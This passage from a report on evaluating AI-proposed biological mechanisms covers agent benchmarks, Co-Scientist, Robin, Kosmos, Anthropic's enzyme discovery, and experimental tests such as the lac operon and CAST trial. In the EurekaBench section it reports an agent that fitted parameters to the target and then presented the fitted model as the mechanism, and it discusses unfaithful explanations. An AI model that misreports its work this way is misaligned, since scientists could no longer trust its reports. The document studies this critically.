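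There are good reasons not to read these scores as a measure of skill in biology. The paper gives no separate result for biological tasks, and replacing real names with neutral ones removes most of the information a biologist would use. Knowing that MEK is a kinase gives a biologist a good idea of what it might do to ERK, but the agent sees only "factor A". The mechanisms are also simpler than real ones in one respect, because Xie and colleagues had to supply equations that the papers didn't contain. Ten reviewers with scientific backgrounds rated the finished tasks highly for coherence, though 17 of the mechanisms had to be rebuilt first.

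The reader is also a language model. It comes from the same company as the best agent's model, so it may interpret that model's prose more easily. A human might do better or worse with the same text.

The test also checks only the direction of the response, so an account of the operon without a repressor could score as well as the true one. In causal-graph terms, MechHypoBench tests whether an agent has found which variables depend on which, and under what conditions, but not whether it has found the parts that connect them.

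### Agents that run their own experiments

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets AI agents collect more data in simulation, as a biologist can when unsure about a mechanism. The benchmark has 26 research problems that human scientists have only partly solved. Ten are in neuroscience, and the rest are in astrophysics, geophysics, plasma physics, computer science and chemistry. In several of the neuroscience problems, the agent can inject current into chosen nerve cells of a simulated worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, and watch how the other cells respond.

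The agent has four hours and up to 1,000 rounds of experiment. At the end it submits a written explanation, a program that turns the explanation into numerical predictions, and a laboratory notebook. Geng and colleagues run the program on data the agent hasn't seen. They also worked with specialists to write 306 yes-or-no questions about whether a mechanism explains or establishes something of scientific interest. Two language models judge whether each answer follows from the submitted mechanism, and they may run the simulator to find out. The judges check separately that the mechanism doesn't contradict basic assumptions of the field.

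| | Predictive accuracy | Insight questions answered | Problems where the mechanism broke a basic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT 6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Human scientists' solutions | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The two strongest agents predicted almost as well as the human solutions but explained much less. When Geng and colleagues compared pairs of the seven agents on the same problem, the more accurate agent had the lower insight score about 40 percent of the time. These results suggest that training a Scientist AI to predict well would not ensure that people learn much from its theories.

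The comparison with humans is somewhat unfair to the agents. Many of the questions came from what human scientists had already learned about these problems, and an agent that discovered something else of interest would get no credit. The humans also had more than four hours. But the judges may have been generous. When they gave credit only for insights that the agent had stated and tested, Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4 to 22.7 percent. A fusion scientist who reviewed several submissions on a reactor problem thought Fable 5.1's was the best and compared it to the work of a master's student.

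The notebooks show how the agents went wrong. In one problem, Fable 5.1 had to explain how the worm steers towards a smell. It gave a detailed account of when a turn ends, based on the voltages of a few nerve cells, but never simulated a turning worm. It also saw a simulated response stay steady for six seconds and concluded that nothing in the circuit adapts slowly, even though a worm might adapt over a minute. In a related problem, Fable 5.1 adjusted the strengths of the connections until the output matched the target, then presented the fitted model as the mechanism. Kaplan and Craver made much the same complaint about the equation for finger movements.

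GPT 6 Astra was more cautious on the steering problem and wrote that it had not established any mechanism. Another problem described two groups of nerve cells that switch each other off, one for moving forwards and one for moving backwards. Astra found that both groups tended to be active together in the simulator, and it did not claim to have found the switch. It also ran some good controls. In one, it tested whether inhibition weakens a cell's response only by lowering its voltage, by adding inhibition along with enough extra excitation to keep the voltage the same. The response to a rhythmic input was still about 36 times smaller, so the voltage couldn't be the whole explanation.

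A specialist can find all of these errors because the agents wrote down what they did and what they concluded. But Geng and colleagues' specialists found some of the reports hard to follow because they used unexplained shorthand and buried the main findings among details of the code.

The agents may fall short partly because of what they were trying to do. When Geng and colleagues included the insight questions in the instructions for two problems, the insight part of Fable 5.1's score rose by 32.5 points on one and 15.8 on the other. This suggests that the agents can investigate more than they do without the questions, but it isn't a practical remedy, because scientists who meet a puzzling observation don't have such a list.

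### Google's Co-Scientist

Benchmarks use mechanisms that someone built or simulated, but Google's Co-Scientist has produced proposals about real cells, and biologists have tested some of them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as a group of agents based on the Gemini language model. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language. Some agents then generate hypotheses from the literature, others criticize them, and a tournament ranks them by debate. The system outputs the ranked hypotheses in writing, with citations and suggested experiments.

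The best example of a mechanism proposed by an AI system comes from research on bacteria. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, spread by exploiting phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. They make their own protein shells to carry their DNA, but not the tails needed to get it into a cell. Researchers led by José Penadés at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs could turn up in many species. Co-Scientist proposed that the shells pick up tails from different phages, and that these tails fit different bacteria.

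This is a mechanism in the full sense, and it predicts that a shell with a tail from another species' phage should be able to enter that species. Penadés and his colleagues already knew the proposal was right, because they had found the same thing in the laboratory. They had not yet published the result, so Co-Scientist couldn't look it up.

Co-Scientist could look up some of the pieces, however. *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the researchers had given the system their own 2023 paper, which showed that cf-PICIs take tails from phages. At the time, they believed this happened only with phages infecting the same cell. Co-Scientist dropped that restriction, and Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces. Combining them was real work, but it was a smaller step than reaching the answer from scratch. A biologist who heard only that the AI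 had matched years of research in a few days would overestimate what the system did.

In the other two cases, the experiments tested drugs more than explanations. Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia. Specialists chose among the suggestions, and some killed leukaemia cells in a dish at doses that patients could plausibly receive. For liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, Co-Scientist proposed targets among the proteins that control how cells read their genes. Drugs against some of those targets reduced scarring in small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue. A drug can work for a reason other than the proposed one, so neither result confirms the mechanism behind the suggestion. Steven O'Reilly, a fibrosis researcher, told *New Scientist* that the liver drugs were already well known to act against scarring.

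The wider evaluation covered only 11 research problems. Specialists compared Co-Scientist's hypotheses with those of three ordinary language models and preferred Co-Scientist overall, with an average rank of 2.36 (1 is best, 4 is worst). Four equally good systems would each average 2.5, so the preference was slight. The specialists rated Co-Scientist's hypotheses 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Its hypotheses also scored steadily higher as it spent more time on a problem, but its own tournament assigned those scores.

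### Robin

Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, also analyses the laboratory results and uses them to choose the next experiment, though people still carry out the experiments. *Scientific slop*, an article on generative AI and genomics, calls this a "lab-in-the-loop" workflow.

Ali Ghareeb and colleagues reported in a 2025 preprint that they had used Robin, an AI system, to look for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. A layer of cells at the back of the eye normally engulfs the worn-out tips of the light-sensing cells. Robin proposed that making this layer engulf more would help, and suggested drugs that might do it. The researchers tested the drugs on cultured cells, and Robin analysed the data. Its next suggestions included ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Ripasudil increased the engulfing.

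Robin then suggested measuring which genes change their activity when ROCK is blocked. The cells made more RNA for ABCA1, a protein that pumps fats out of cells, and Robin proposed that this might be part of the explanation. Tests supported the drug's effect on cultured cells. The role of ABCA1 was much less certain, because more ABCA1 might help cells engulf debris, or cells that have engulfed more debris might need more ABCA1 to get rid of the fat. Blocking ROCK in cells without ABCA1 would help distinguish these possibilities. Neither the drug's effect on cultured cells nor the RNA measurement shows that the drug would help a patient.

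### Kosmos

In their 2025 paper on Kosmos, Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues measured how reliable this kind of interpretation is. Kosmos is a later system from Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse. It takes a dataset and a research goal, works for up to 12 hours, and writes a report in which each statement cites either the code that produced it or a published paper, so a reader can check one statement at a time.

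Outside scientists did this for 102 statements from three reports.

| Kind of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations that combine findings | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

Most of a proposed mechanism is usually interpretation. In one report, Kosmos proposed that certain nerve cells are vulnerable in old age because they make less of the flippases, proteins that keep a particular fat on the inner side of the cell's membrane. The fat would then appear on the outside and prompt the brain's immune cells to engulf the cell. The RNA measurements could show a drop in the activity of the flippase genes, but not cells being engulfed. Kosmos inferred the later steps by combining the drop with what biologists already knew.

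If three interpretive steps each had an independent 57.9 percent chance of being right, all three would be right about 19 percent of the time. Errors in a real report probably aren't independent. The percentages also imply that only about 19 of the 102 statements were interpretations, so the true accuracy rate for interpretations could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 percent. Even so, the overall figure of 79.4 percent is misleading for a reader deciding whether to believe a mechanism.

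### The enzyme system that Anthropic announced

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models had found a previously unknown enzyme system in phages. The search began with reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents spent 21 hours on a database of DNA sequences, found more than 200,000 of their genes and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a string of short repeats beside the gene for one of these enzymes and a gene for a protein of unknown function. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, has a similar layout.

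Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that earlier research had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic claims only that Claude recognized the repeats next to it and what they might mean.

By the standards of this report, ART is not yet a mechanism. Claude found some parts and their arrangement along the DNA, but nobody knows what the parts do together, so there isn't yet a phenomenon to explain. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but said they don't demonstrate gene editing or show what is happening mechanistically. Anthropic's own scientists did the laboratory work, and the company says its first experiments suggest the system could be programmable,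 as CRISPR is. It released the results as a preprint, which other scientists have not yet reviewed.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings, but they had shared key ones with Claude while using it regularly over three years to write code and draft manuscripts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his concern that Anthropic might have used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists cannot access them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. According to NDTV, there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

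Both accounts could be true, since anyone could search the DNA sequences and two groups can notice the same repeats. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. If Mestre's group did find the same pattern first, the pattern is more believable, but Anthropic's claim to have discovered it is weaker.

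Outsiders can check whether the repeats exist by looking at the sequences, but it is much harder for them to check whether Claude found the repeats without help. The Irish Times notes that Anthropic's report did not give the precise prompts. If Anthropic published these, along with a full record of what each agent searched and why it chose its leads, other scientists could trace the discovery much as they could trace Adam's experiments. To learn what was in Claude's training data, they would still have to rely on Anthropic or on an auditor with access to the data.

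## Testing a proposed mechanism by experiment

An AI explaining how a cell responds to lactose could name any of the cell's thousands of proteins. Biologists need experiments to find out which proteins take part, whether they act on one another as the AI describes, and whether the steps together produce the response.

### Does the part belong?

In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism for a phenomenon if scientists can change the phenomenon by changing the part, and can also change the part by changing the phenomenon. In a bottom-up experiment, they stimulate or inhibit the part and observe the phenomenon. In a top-down experiment, they trigger the phenomenon and observe the part. If neither experiment has any effect, the part is irrelevant to the phenomenon.

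Top-down and bottom-up experiments each catch errors that the other misses. When someone does mental arithmetic, blood flow rises in the active regions of the brain, so a top-down experiment would count blood flow as part of the mechanism. But Craver argues that preventing the rise wouldn't prevent the person from doing the arithmetic, which makes the rise a side effect. Bottom-up experiments alone would include too much in the mechanism, such as the heart, because stopping it also stops the arithmetic.

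The main objection concerns the top-down half. Craver wanted these manipulations to be interventions in Woodward's sense, so a manipulation of the whole would have to affect the part only through the whole. But the cell's response to lactose consists of the repressor's release, the copying of the genes and so on, so nobody can change the response without directly changing some of those things. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, conclude that Craver's account implies either that no part ever belongs to a mechanism or that belonging is a form of causation, which Craver had denied. Krickel summarizes the charge as inconsistency, since the account uses a theory of causation to define a relation that isn't supposed to be causal.

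Craver then revised the test with Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*. They treat the phenomenon as an input and an output, and a part belongs if it lies causally between them. Three experiments are enough to show this. For the operon, the input is lactose and the output is β-galactosidase:

- Add lactose but prevent the repressor from letting go. The enzyme should fail to appear.
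- Disable the repressor without adding lactose. The enzyme should appear.
- Add lactose and watch the repressor. It should leave the operator.

The changes to the part in the first two experiments must also be similar in kind and size to what the part does in the third, because a cell with a hundred times the normal amount of a protein may do things that the normal amount never causes.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the revised test reduces mechanistic explanation to ordinary causal explanation. This hardly affects laboratory work, since biologists would add the same lactose to the same cells on either view. Their other objection does affect it, because although passing the test shows that a part belongs to the mechanism, failing it doesn't show that the part is irrelevant. Craver and his co-authors accept this and give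 the example of the kidneys, which regulate how concentrated the blood is. Removing one kidney doesn't disrupt this, because the other takes over, yet both belong to the mechanism. So if a biologist removes a part that an AI has proposed and sees no effect, they can't yet rule it out.

### How biologists established the operon's mechanism

In the 1940s, the leading idea about the *lac* system was that lactose converts an inactive precursor, already present in the cell, into the enzyme β-galactosidase. Monod and his colleagues tested this by giving bacteria radioactive amino acids before or after adding an inducer. If the idea were right, the enzyme would be made of material the cells had before the inducer was added. According to Macmillan's *Discovery of the lac System*, a genetics textbook, the radioactivity showed that the cells were instead building new enzyme molecules, which appeared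 within about three minutes.

Experiments also ruled out the natural idea that the inducer works by attaching to the enzyme itself. In *From enzymatic adaptation to allosteric transitions*, Monod (1965) describes how his group compared many relatives of lactose. Some that the enzyme couldn't digest were powerful inducers, and some that it digested well didn't induce at all. Mutants whose altered enzyme couldn't bind these sugars still responded normally to inducers. The inducer therefore had to act on something else in the cell.

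By then the group had mutants that made the enzyme with or without an inducer. The mutation was in a gene called *i*, separate from *z*, the gene for the enzyme. The mutant *i* gene might produce an internal inducer that the normal gene doesn't, or the normal *i* gene might produce a repressor that the mutant lacks. Monod had favoured an internal-inducer theory.

Arthur Pardee, François Jacob and Monod distinguished between these explanations in the late 1950s by mating bacteria. A male bacterium injects its chromosome, but almost none of its other contents, into a female. The males had normal copies of both genes, and the females had the mutant *i* and a broken *z*. Without inducer, neither parent could make the enzyme by itself.

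The females began to make the enzyme at full speed within minutes of receiving *z*. Both explanations predicted this, because the female's cell would contain either an internal inducer or no repressor. But after an hour or more, production stopped, and adding an inducer restarted it. If the female's own *i* gene had been producing an internal inducer, production should have continued. The halt made sense if the male's *i* gene had been slowly building up repressor. No enzyme appeared in the reverse cross, in which males with both mutant genes mated with normal females. If the incoming *i* gene had made an internal inducer, it should have switched on the female's *z*.

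A repressor has to act on something. *Genetics of the bacterial cell* (Jacob, 1965) compares the system to a house with two doors, each controlled by a radio receiver, and two transmitters that send a signal to keep the doors shut. If one transmitter breaks, the other keeps both doors shut, but if one receiver breaks, only its own door opens. A bacterium normally has one copy of these genes, so a broken transmitter and a broken receiver look the same. Jacob and his colleagues therefore built bacteria called partial diploids, which carry a second copy of the *lac* region on a separate piece of DNA.

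| Mutation in one of the two copies | What the partial diploid should do |
|---|---|
| *i* makes no working repressor | Both sets of genes stay off without inducer, because the other copy supplies repressor |
| Operator can't bind the repressor | Only the genes beside that operator are always on |
| *i* makes a repressor that can't recognize the inducer | Both sets of genes stay off even with inducer |

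Jacob, Perrin and colleagues (1960), in *L'opéron*, reported both the prediction about the operator and the result. They looked for the mutants in cells with two normal *i* genes, where damage to one would not show. To tell which copy of *z* was active, they used versions that make a defective enzyme, which they could measure separately with antibodies. Only the genes on the same piece of DNA as the damaged operator escaped control. This showed that the operator does not work by making a substance of its own, because such a substance would have reached both copies.

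Monod and his colleagues also found mutants like those in the table's last row. These helped exclude a more complicated account in which one molecule recognizes the inducer and another recognizes the operator, since both kinds of *i* mutation affected the same gene. But experiments in living cells, including genetic ones, couldn't determine what had gone wrong in these mutants. As *Superrepressors of the lac Operon* points out, the altered repressor might bind the inducer poorly, hold the operator too tightly, or bind the inducer normally but fail to release the operator.

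It also wasn't clear whether the repressor was a protein or RNA, which could recognize the operator by pairing with its DNA. Suzanne Bourgeois and colleagues showed that some *i* mutations create signals that stop protein synthesis early, and that mutations elsewhere, known to let the cell read past such signals, restored the repressor. Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill then isolated the repressor in 1966. In a test tube, it bound to DNA containing the operator and came off when they added an inducer, as the mutants had implied.

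Some predictions in this history were confirmed even though the claims behind them were false. Jacob and colleagues had also predicted operator mutations that would switch the whole group of genes off, and they found mutants that seemed to fit. Jonathan Beckwith and others later traced these to the *z* gene, where an early stop signal also reduces the output of the genes after it. Monod correctly predicted from his theory of internal inducers that a certain molecule would block production of a different enzyme, but the theory was wrong. Each prediction came true because a rival explanation implied the same result.

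### When removing a part has no effect

Biologists who study zebrafish have two common ways to find out what a gene does. They can mutate it, or leave it intact and inject a morpholino, a short synthetic molecule that sticks to the gene's RNA and blocks production of the protein. The second method is called a knockdown. The two methods should agree, but in 2015 Fatma Kok, Nathan Lawson and colleagues reported that about 80 percent of the defects seen in published knockdowns did not appear in the corresponding mutants.

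The obvious explanation was that morpholinos have off-target effects, meaning they damage something other than the intended gene. In 2015, Andrea Rossi, Didier Stainier and colleagues tested whether this toxicity explained the difference between knockdowns and mutants, using *egfl7*, a gene active in developing blood vessels. *Genotype to Phenotype* recounts that the team made the mutants with TALENs, a gene-editing tool. Fish with knockdowns had severe vessel defects, while most mutants looked normal.

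The team injected the morpholino into the mutants. If the morpholino had been harming embryos through some other target, it should have harmed the mutants as much as normal fish, but it harmed them much less. The team also found that the mutants, but not the knockdowns, made more of several related proteins called Emilins. Adding Emilin RNA to the knockdowns partly repaired their vessels. Apparently the mutants had compensated for the missing protein in a way that fish that lost it suddenly had not.

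*Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* describes a result similar to the one for *egfl7* in *actc1b*, a muscle gene. Mutants had only mild defects because they made more of a related protein, but knockdowns had severe muscle disease. *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis* reports that *tmem33* mutants grew longer arteries than normal embryos did when both received the same low dose of the matching morpholino. This again suggests that much of the knockdown's effect came from blocking the intended gene.

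These cases don't show that knockdowns are generally trustworthy. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, treat off-target effects and compensation as alternative explanations for such disagreements, and a biologist has to find out which applies to her gene. Compensation doesn't occur reliably. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* notes that it can be present in older fish and absent in younger ones with the same mutation.

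In 2019, El-Brolosy, Stainier and colleagues found that the breakdown of the mutant gene's faulty RNA triggers the compensation. Mutants that produced no RNA from the gene didn't compensate, and some of them had the defects that ordinary mutants lacked. This suggests that a biologist who sees no effect from a mutation can check for compensation more directly by deleting the gene's promoter, or the whole gene, and looking again.

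In simple redundancy, unlike compensation, the backup is already active. Zebrafish have two similar muscle genes, *smyd1a* and *smyd1b*. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* reports that fish without *smyd1b* don't make more *smyd1a*, although experimenters can rescue them by supplying extra *smyd1a*. Measuring whether related genes become more active would miss this kind of backup, so removing both genes together is the better test.

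### When the effect comes from something else

Experiments can also make an irrelevant part look essential. In 2019 Ann Lin, Jason Sheltzer and colleagues examined a group of cancer drugs, several of them already in clinical trials. Earlier studies, mostly with knockdowns and drugs, had indicated that cancer cells needed the proteins these drugs were meant to block. But when Lin and colleagues deleted the genes for those proteins with CRISPR, the cells kept growing. The drugs killed cells without the target proteins just as well, so they were not working by the proposed mechanism. One of them, OTS964, turned out to act by blocking a different protein, CDK11.

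A drug has the same effect on its unintended targets each time, so repeating the original experiment would have confirmed the mistake. A stronger test is to give the drug to cells that lack its intended target. If the drug works through that target, these cells should be insensitive to it, just as the *egfl7* mutants were less sensitive to the morpholino.

A result that agrees with the proposal deserves the same scrutiny as one that doesn't. Balciunas (2018), in *Fish mutant, where is thy phenotype?*, warns that biologists are prone to confirmation bias when a mutant shows the defect they hoped for. He recommends making a second, independent mutation in the same gene. An unintended mutation elsewhere in the genome is unlikely to accompany both.

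Even an error-free experiment can lead to the wrong account of what a part does. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* with the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors that ran early video games and whose workings engineers fully understand. They simulated the chip running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as one of its behaviours.

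First they disabled one transistor at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to parts of a brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered to some games but not others. These transistors belong to simple circuits, such as ones that add binary digits, which the games happen to use in different ways. A neuroscientist who didn't know this might wrongly conclude that a transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* was specialized for that game.

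Jonas and Kording also tried several methods that neuroscientists apply to brain recordings. Some transistors switched more often when the last pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, much as some brain cells respond to particular images. But these transistors didn't directly control the pixel's brightness. Averaging the activity of whole regions produced rhythms like those seen in the brain. Another method picked out the chip's clock signal, but the results didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

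Neuroscientists can fairly reply that a chip is not a brain, and that they would choose simpler behaviours than a whole video game. An experimenter who disabled transistors and tested whether the chip could still add two numbers would have had a much better chance of finding the adder. The same lesson applies to testing a mechanism proposed by an AI. Removing a part can show that the phenomenon depends on it, but the experimenter learns what the part contributes only by choosing a behaviour narrow enough to isolate that contribution. Jacob and Monod's group did this by measuring single enzymes, using inducers that the cell couldn't digest. If they had measured only whether the bacteria survived on lactose, a broken permease and a broken β-galactosidase would have looked much alike.

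### How often published results hold up

An AI builds most of a proposed mechanism from published experiments, so the reliability of those experiments limits how much anyone should trust the proposal before testing it.

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers published between 2010 and 2012. Timothy Errington and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had completed only 50 experiments, from 23 papers. No paper described any of the 193 experiments fully enough for the team to design a repeat without asking the original authors, and about a third of the time the authors gave little or no help. Independent reviewers approved each plan before the work began.

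The team judged each effect by up to five criteria, such as whether the repeat gave a statistically significant result in the same direction. The repeat succeeded on most criteria 40 percent of the time when the original experiment had found an effect, and 80 percent of the time when it had not. The typical effect was 85 percent smaller in the repeat than in the original.

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2025) took a less selective sample, choosing experiments from a broad range of Brazilian biomedical papers. Each experiment used one of three common methods: a test of cell survival, a measurement of RNA, or a maze test of anxiety in rodents. A network of 56 laboratories produced 97 valid repeats of 47 experiments. Between 15 and 45 percent of the experiments replicated, depending on the criterion, and the original effects were on average about 60 percent larger than those in the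 repeats.

A failed repeat doesn't prove that the original was wrong, since the cells may have changed or the second team may have lacked a necessary skill. The replication rates are for single experiments, whereas a link such as MEK's effect on ERK has support from hundreds of laboratories that used it in their own work and would have noticed if it failed. But if an AI supports a link with one paper, a reader who starts out 90 percent confident in it is probably too trusting.

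### From single links to a whole chain

Suppose a mechanism has six links, and each has a 90 percent chance of being real. If the chances are independent, the probability that all six are real is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

To be 90 percent confident in a whole chain of six independent links, a biologist would need to be about 98 percent confident in each link. But the links often aren't independent. If all six rest on the same unreliable antibody, the chain may be more likely to be entirely right than it would be with independent links, and also more likely to be entirely wrong.

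Chemical regulators face this problem whenever they use a laboratory result to predict harm to people or wildlife. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has them write the chain down as an adverse outcome pathway, which starts with a chemical acting on a molecule, passes through measurable "key events", and ends in harm. The OECD's guidance asks for three kinds of evidence, and assessors rate each as high, moderate or low.

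A well-studied pathway in fish shows what these involve. It starts when a chemical blocks aromatase, the enzyme that makes the hormone estradiol:

aromatase blocked → less estradiol → less vitellogenin → fewer eggs → smaller population

Vitellogenin is a protein that the liver makes in response to estradiol. It travels through the blood to the ovaries, where developing eggs absorb it as yolk.

**Biological plausibility** is how well each link fits what biologists already know. The first two links rate highly, because aromatase makes estradiol and estradiol switches on the vitellogenin gene. The link from vitellogenin to the number of eggs is plausible but less certain, since a fish with less yolk protein might lay smaller eggs instead of fewer.

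**Essentiality**, the bottom-up half of Craver's test, is whether blocking an event prevents the later ones. Daniel Villeneuve and colleagues exposed female fathead minnows to fadrozole, a drug that blocks aromatase, for eight days and then moved them to clean water. Estradiol recovered, and vitellogenin followed. This is good evidence that the early events matter, but weaker evidence for vitellogenin's role in egg-laying, because removing the drug lets everything recover together. Restoring vitellogenin alone, while the drug still blocked aromatase, would test that role much more directly, but it would be difficult.

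**Empirical concordance** means that the data show the pattern expected if one event causes the next. The first event should occur at the same or lower doses, begin earlier, and affect at least as many animals. In the minnows, estradiol falls within a day of exposure, while the effect on vitellogenin takes longer to develop. Other chemicals that lower vitellogenin by different routes also reduce egg-laying, which makes it less likely that fadrozole reduces egg-laying through a separate effect unrelated to vitellogenin.

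The criteria show where the chain is weakest, but they don't produce a probability for the whole pathway, and assessors may disagree about a rating. They can also mislead if the animal compensates. For example, fish exposed to low doses may make more aromatase and partly restore their estradiol, so a measurement taken after a week could miss an early event.

### A true link in a false chain

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that come too early, and those who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these premature beats, and many prescribed them in the belief that this would save lives:

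drug ⊣ premature beats → fatal arrhythmia → death

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the whole chain. The investigators first gave each patient the drugs and admitted to the main trial only those whose premature beats the drugs suppressed, which confirmed the first link in every patient admitted. They then randomly assigned 1,498 patients to encainide, flecainide or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs had raised the death rate from 3.5 to 8.3 percent.

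The first link was true, and premature beats did correlate with death. But they may have been mostly a sign of a damaged heart rather than a cause of death. The drugs also slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract, which in damaged muscle can start the arrhythmias they were meant to prevent. The diagram omitted this effect because it had no arrow from the drug to fatal arrhythmia.

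Further tests of the first link could not have revealed this, so someone had to change the first variable and measure the last. A mechanism that an AI proposes to identify a drug target needs the same test, even if every link has good evidence, because evidence for each link doesn't rule out other paths.

### Do causal claims need both kinds of evidence?

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence both that the cause and effect are correlated in the right way and that a mechanism connects them. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. A correlation may come from a common cause, which a known mechanism makes less likely. A mechanism may exist and yet make no overall difference, or do harm, because another mechanism works against it. CAST is a good example of this second weakness.

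Critics reply that medicine has often managed without knowing the mechanism. Surgeons knew that ether made patients unconscious long before anyone could explain how. Jeremy Howick (2011) uses cases like this to argue that good comparative studies can be enough. Alex Broadbent (2011) objects that demanding a mechanism could delay action on well-supported findings. By the early 1960s, for example, the statistical evidence that smoking causes lung cancer was strong, but much of the molecular detail was still unknown.

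Defenders answer that the thesis requires evidence *that* a mechanism exists, not an account of its details. In 2011, Phyllis Illari drew a related distinction between what the evidence is about and how scientists obtained it. A large randomized trial can support both claims at once, since a strong, repeatable effect with no common cause behind it must come about somehow. This answers the objection from the case of ether, but if a trial can supply both kinds of evidence by itself, the thesis requires little that a careful trial doesn't already provide.

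The dispute about causal claims in general matters less when the claim under test is itself a mechanism, because a laboratory then needs both a test of the overall effect and experiments on each link. A trial can show that a drug works without showing that it works by the route an AI has described, as with the cancer drugs that worked without their targets. Experiments on each link do not show that the route makes a difference overall, as CAST demonstrates.

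### What to test first

Few laboratories have the resources to test every link. Suppose a chain has six independent links, five with a 95 percent chance of being real and one with a 60 percent chance. The whole chain then has a 46 percent chance of being real. Confirming one of the strong links raises that to only 49 percent, while confirming the weak one raises it to 77 percent. The weak link is also far more likely to be refuted, in which case the laboratory would not need to test the rest.

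The order of the tests should also depend on how long each one takes. If a single failure is enough to reject the proposal, the laboratory should start with the test that has the highest chance of failure per day. For example, one test might take two days and have a 10 percent chance of failure, while another takes two weeks and has a 40 percent chance. Running the short test first takes 14.6 days on average, because one time in ten the long test becomes unnecessary. Running the long test first takes 15.2 days on average.

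These rules treat each link as either real or not. When there are specific rival mechanisms, as there were for the *i* gene, it is better to choose an experiment for which they predict different results. Scoring experiments by information gain would lead to the same choice.

Take Robin's proposal that the ROCK blocker ripasudil makes eye cells engulf more debris partly by raising ABCA1. A reasonable order of work would be:

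1. Search existing data for results that the proposal rules out, such as cells without ABCA1 that respond normally to a ROCK blocker. This costs almost nothing. Ask the AI for the best rival explanation at the same time. Here it is the reverse, that more engulfing raises ABCA1.
2. Test the phenomenon and the weakest link together. Compare cells with and without ABCA1, each with and without ripasudil. The normal cells show whether the original effect repeats. If the drug increases engulfing just as much in cells without ABCA1, then ABCA1 is not needed, unless a related pump has taken over. The untreated cells without ABCA1 show whether they are simply too sick to engulf anything.
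3. If the effect disappears without ABCA1, put the gene back. The effect should return. If it doesn't, the editing probably damaged something else.
4. Check that the drug works through ROCK. Human cells have two versions of the enzyme, ROCK1 and ROCK2, so removing one may have no effect. In cells that survive without both, engulfing should already be high and ripasudil should add little.
5. Raise ABCA1 without the drug, to an amount close to what the drug produces. If engulfing doesn't increase, ABCA1 may be necessary but isn't enough by itself.
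6. Measure ABCA1 and engulfing at several times and doses. ABCA1 should rise first, and at doses no higher than those that increase engulfing.
7. Test the outcome that matters, first in animals and then in a randomized trial. More engulfing in a dish is to vision roughly what fewer premature beats were to survival.

A laboratory that can afford only one new experiment should do the second. It needs only four groups of cells, and Robin's explanation and its main rival predict different results for one of those groups. The trial comes last because it costs the most, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs the trial more than the other six.

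## Checking that the explanation matches the model and is understood

The names of drugs that block MEK usually end in "-metinib". An AI might use a drug's name to predict that it will lower ERK activity, and then explain the prediction with the textbook mechanism, in which the drug blocks MEK. Both the prediction and the mechanism would be correct, so no experiment on cells would reveal that the AI had relied on the name. But a biologist who trusted the explanation would also trust the AI's prediction for a MEK blocker with an unfamiliar name, and that prediction might be wrong.

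An explanation is faithful if it states what the prediction actually depended on. Even a faithful explanation doesn't help if the reader misunderstands it, and people are poor judges of whether they have understood a mechanism. So faithfulness and understanding need separate checks.

### Giving the explanation to a separate reader

MechHypoBench gives a written mechanism to a separate reader and scores the reader's predictions against the true mechanism. Researchers test faithfulness by comparing the reader's predictions with those of the AI that wrote the explanation.

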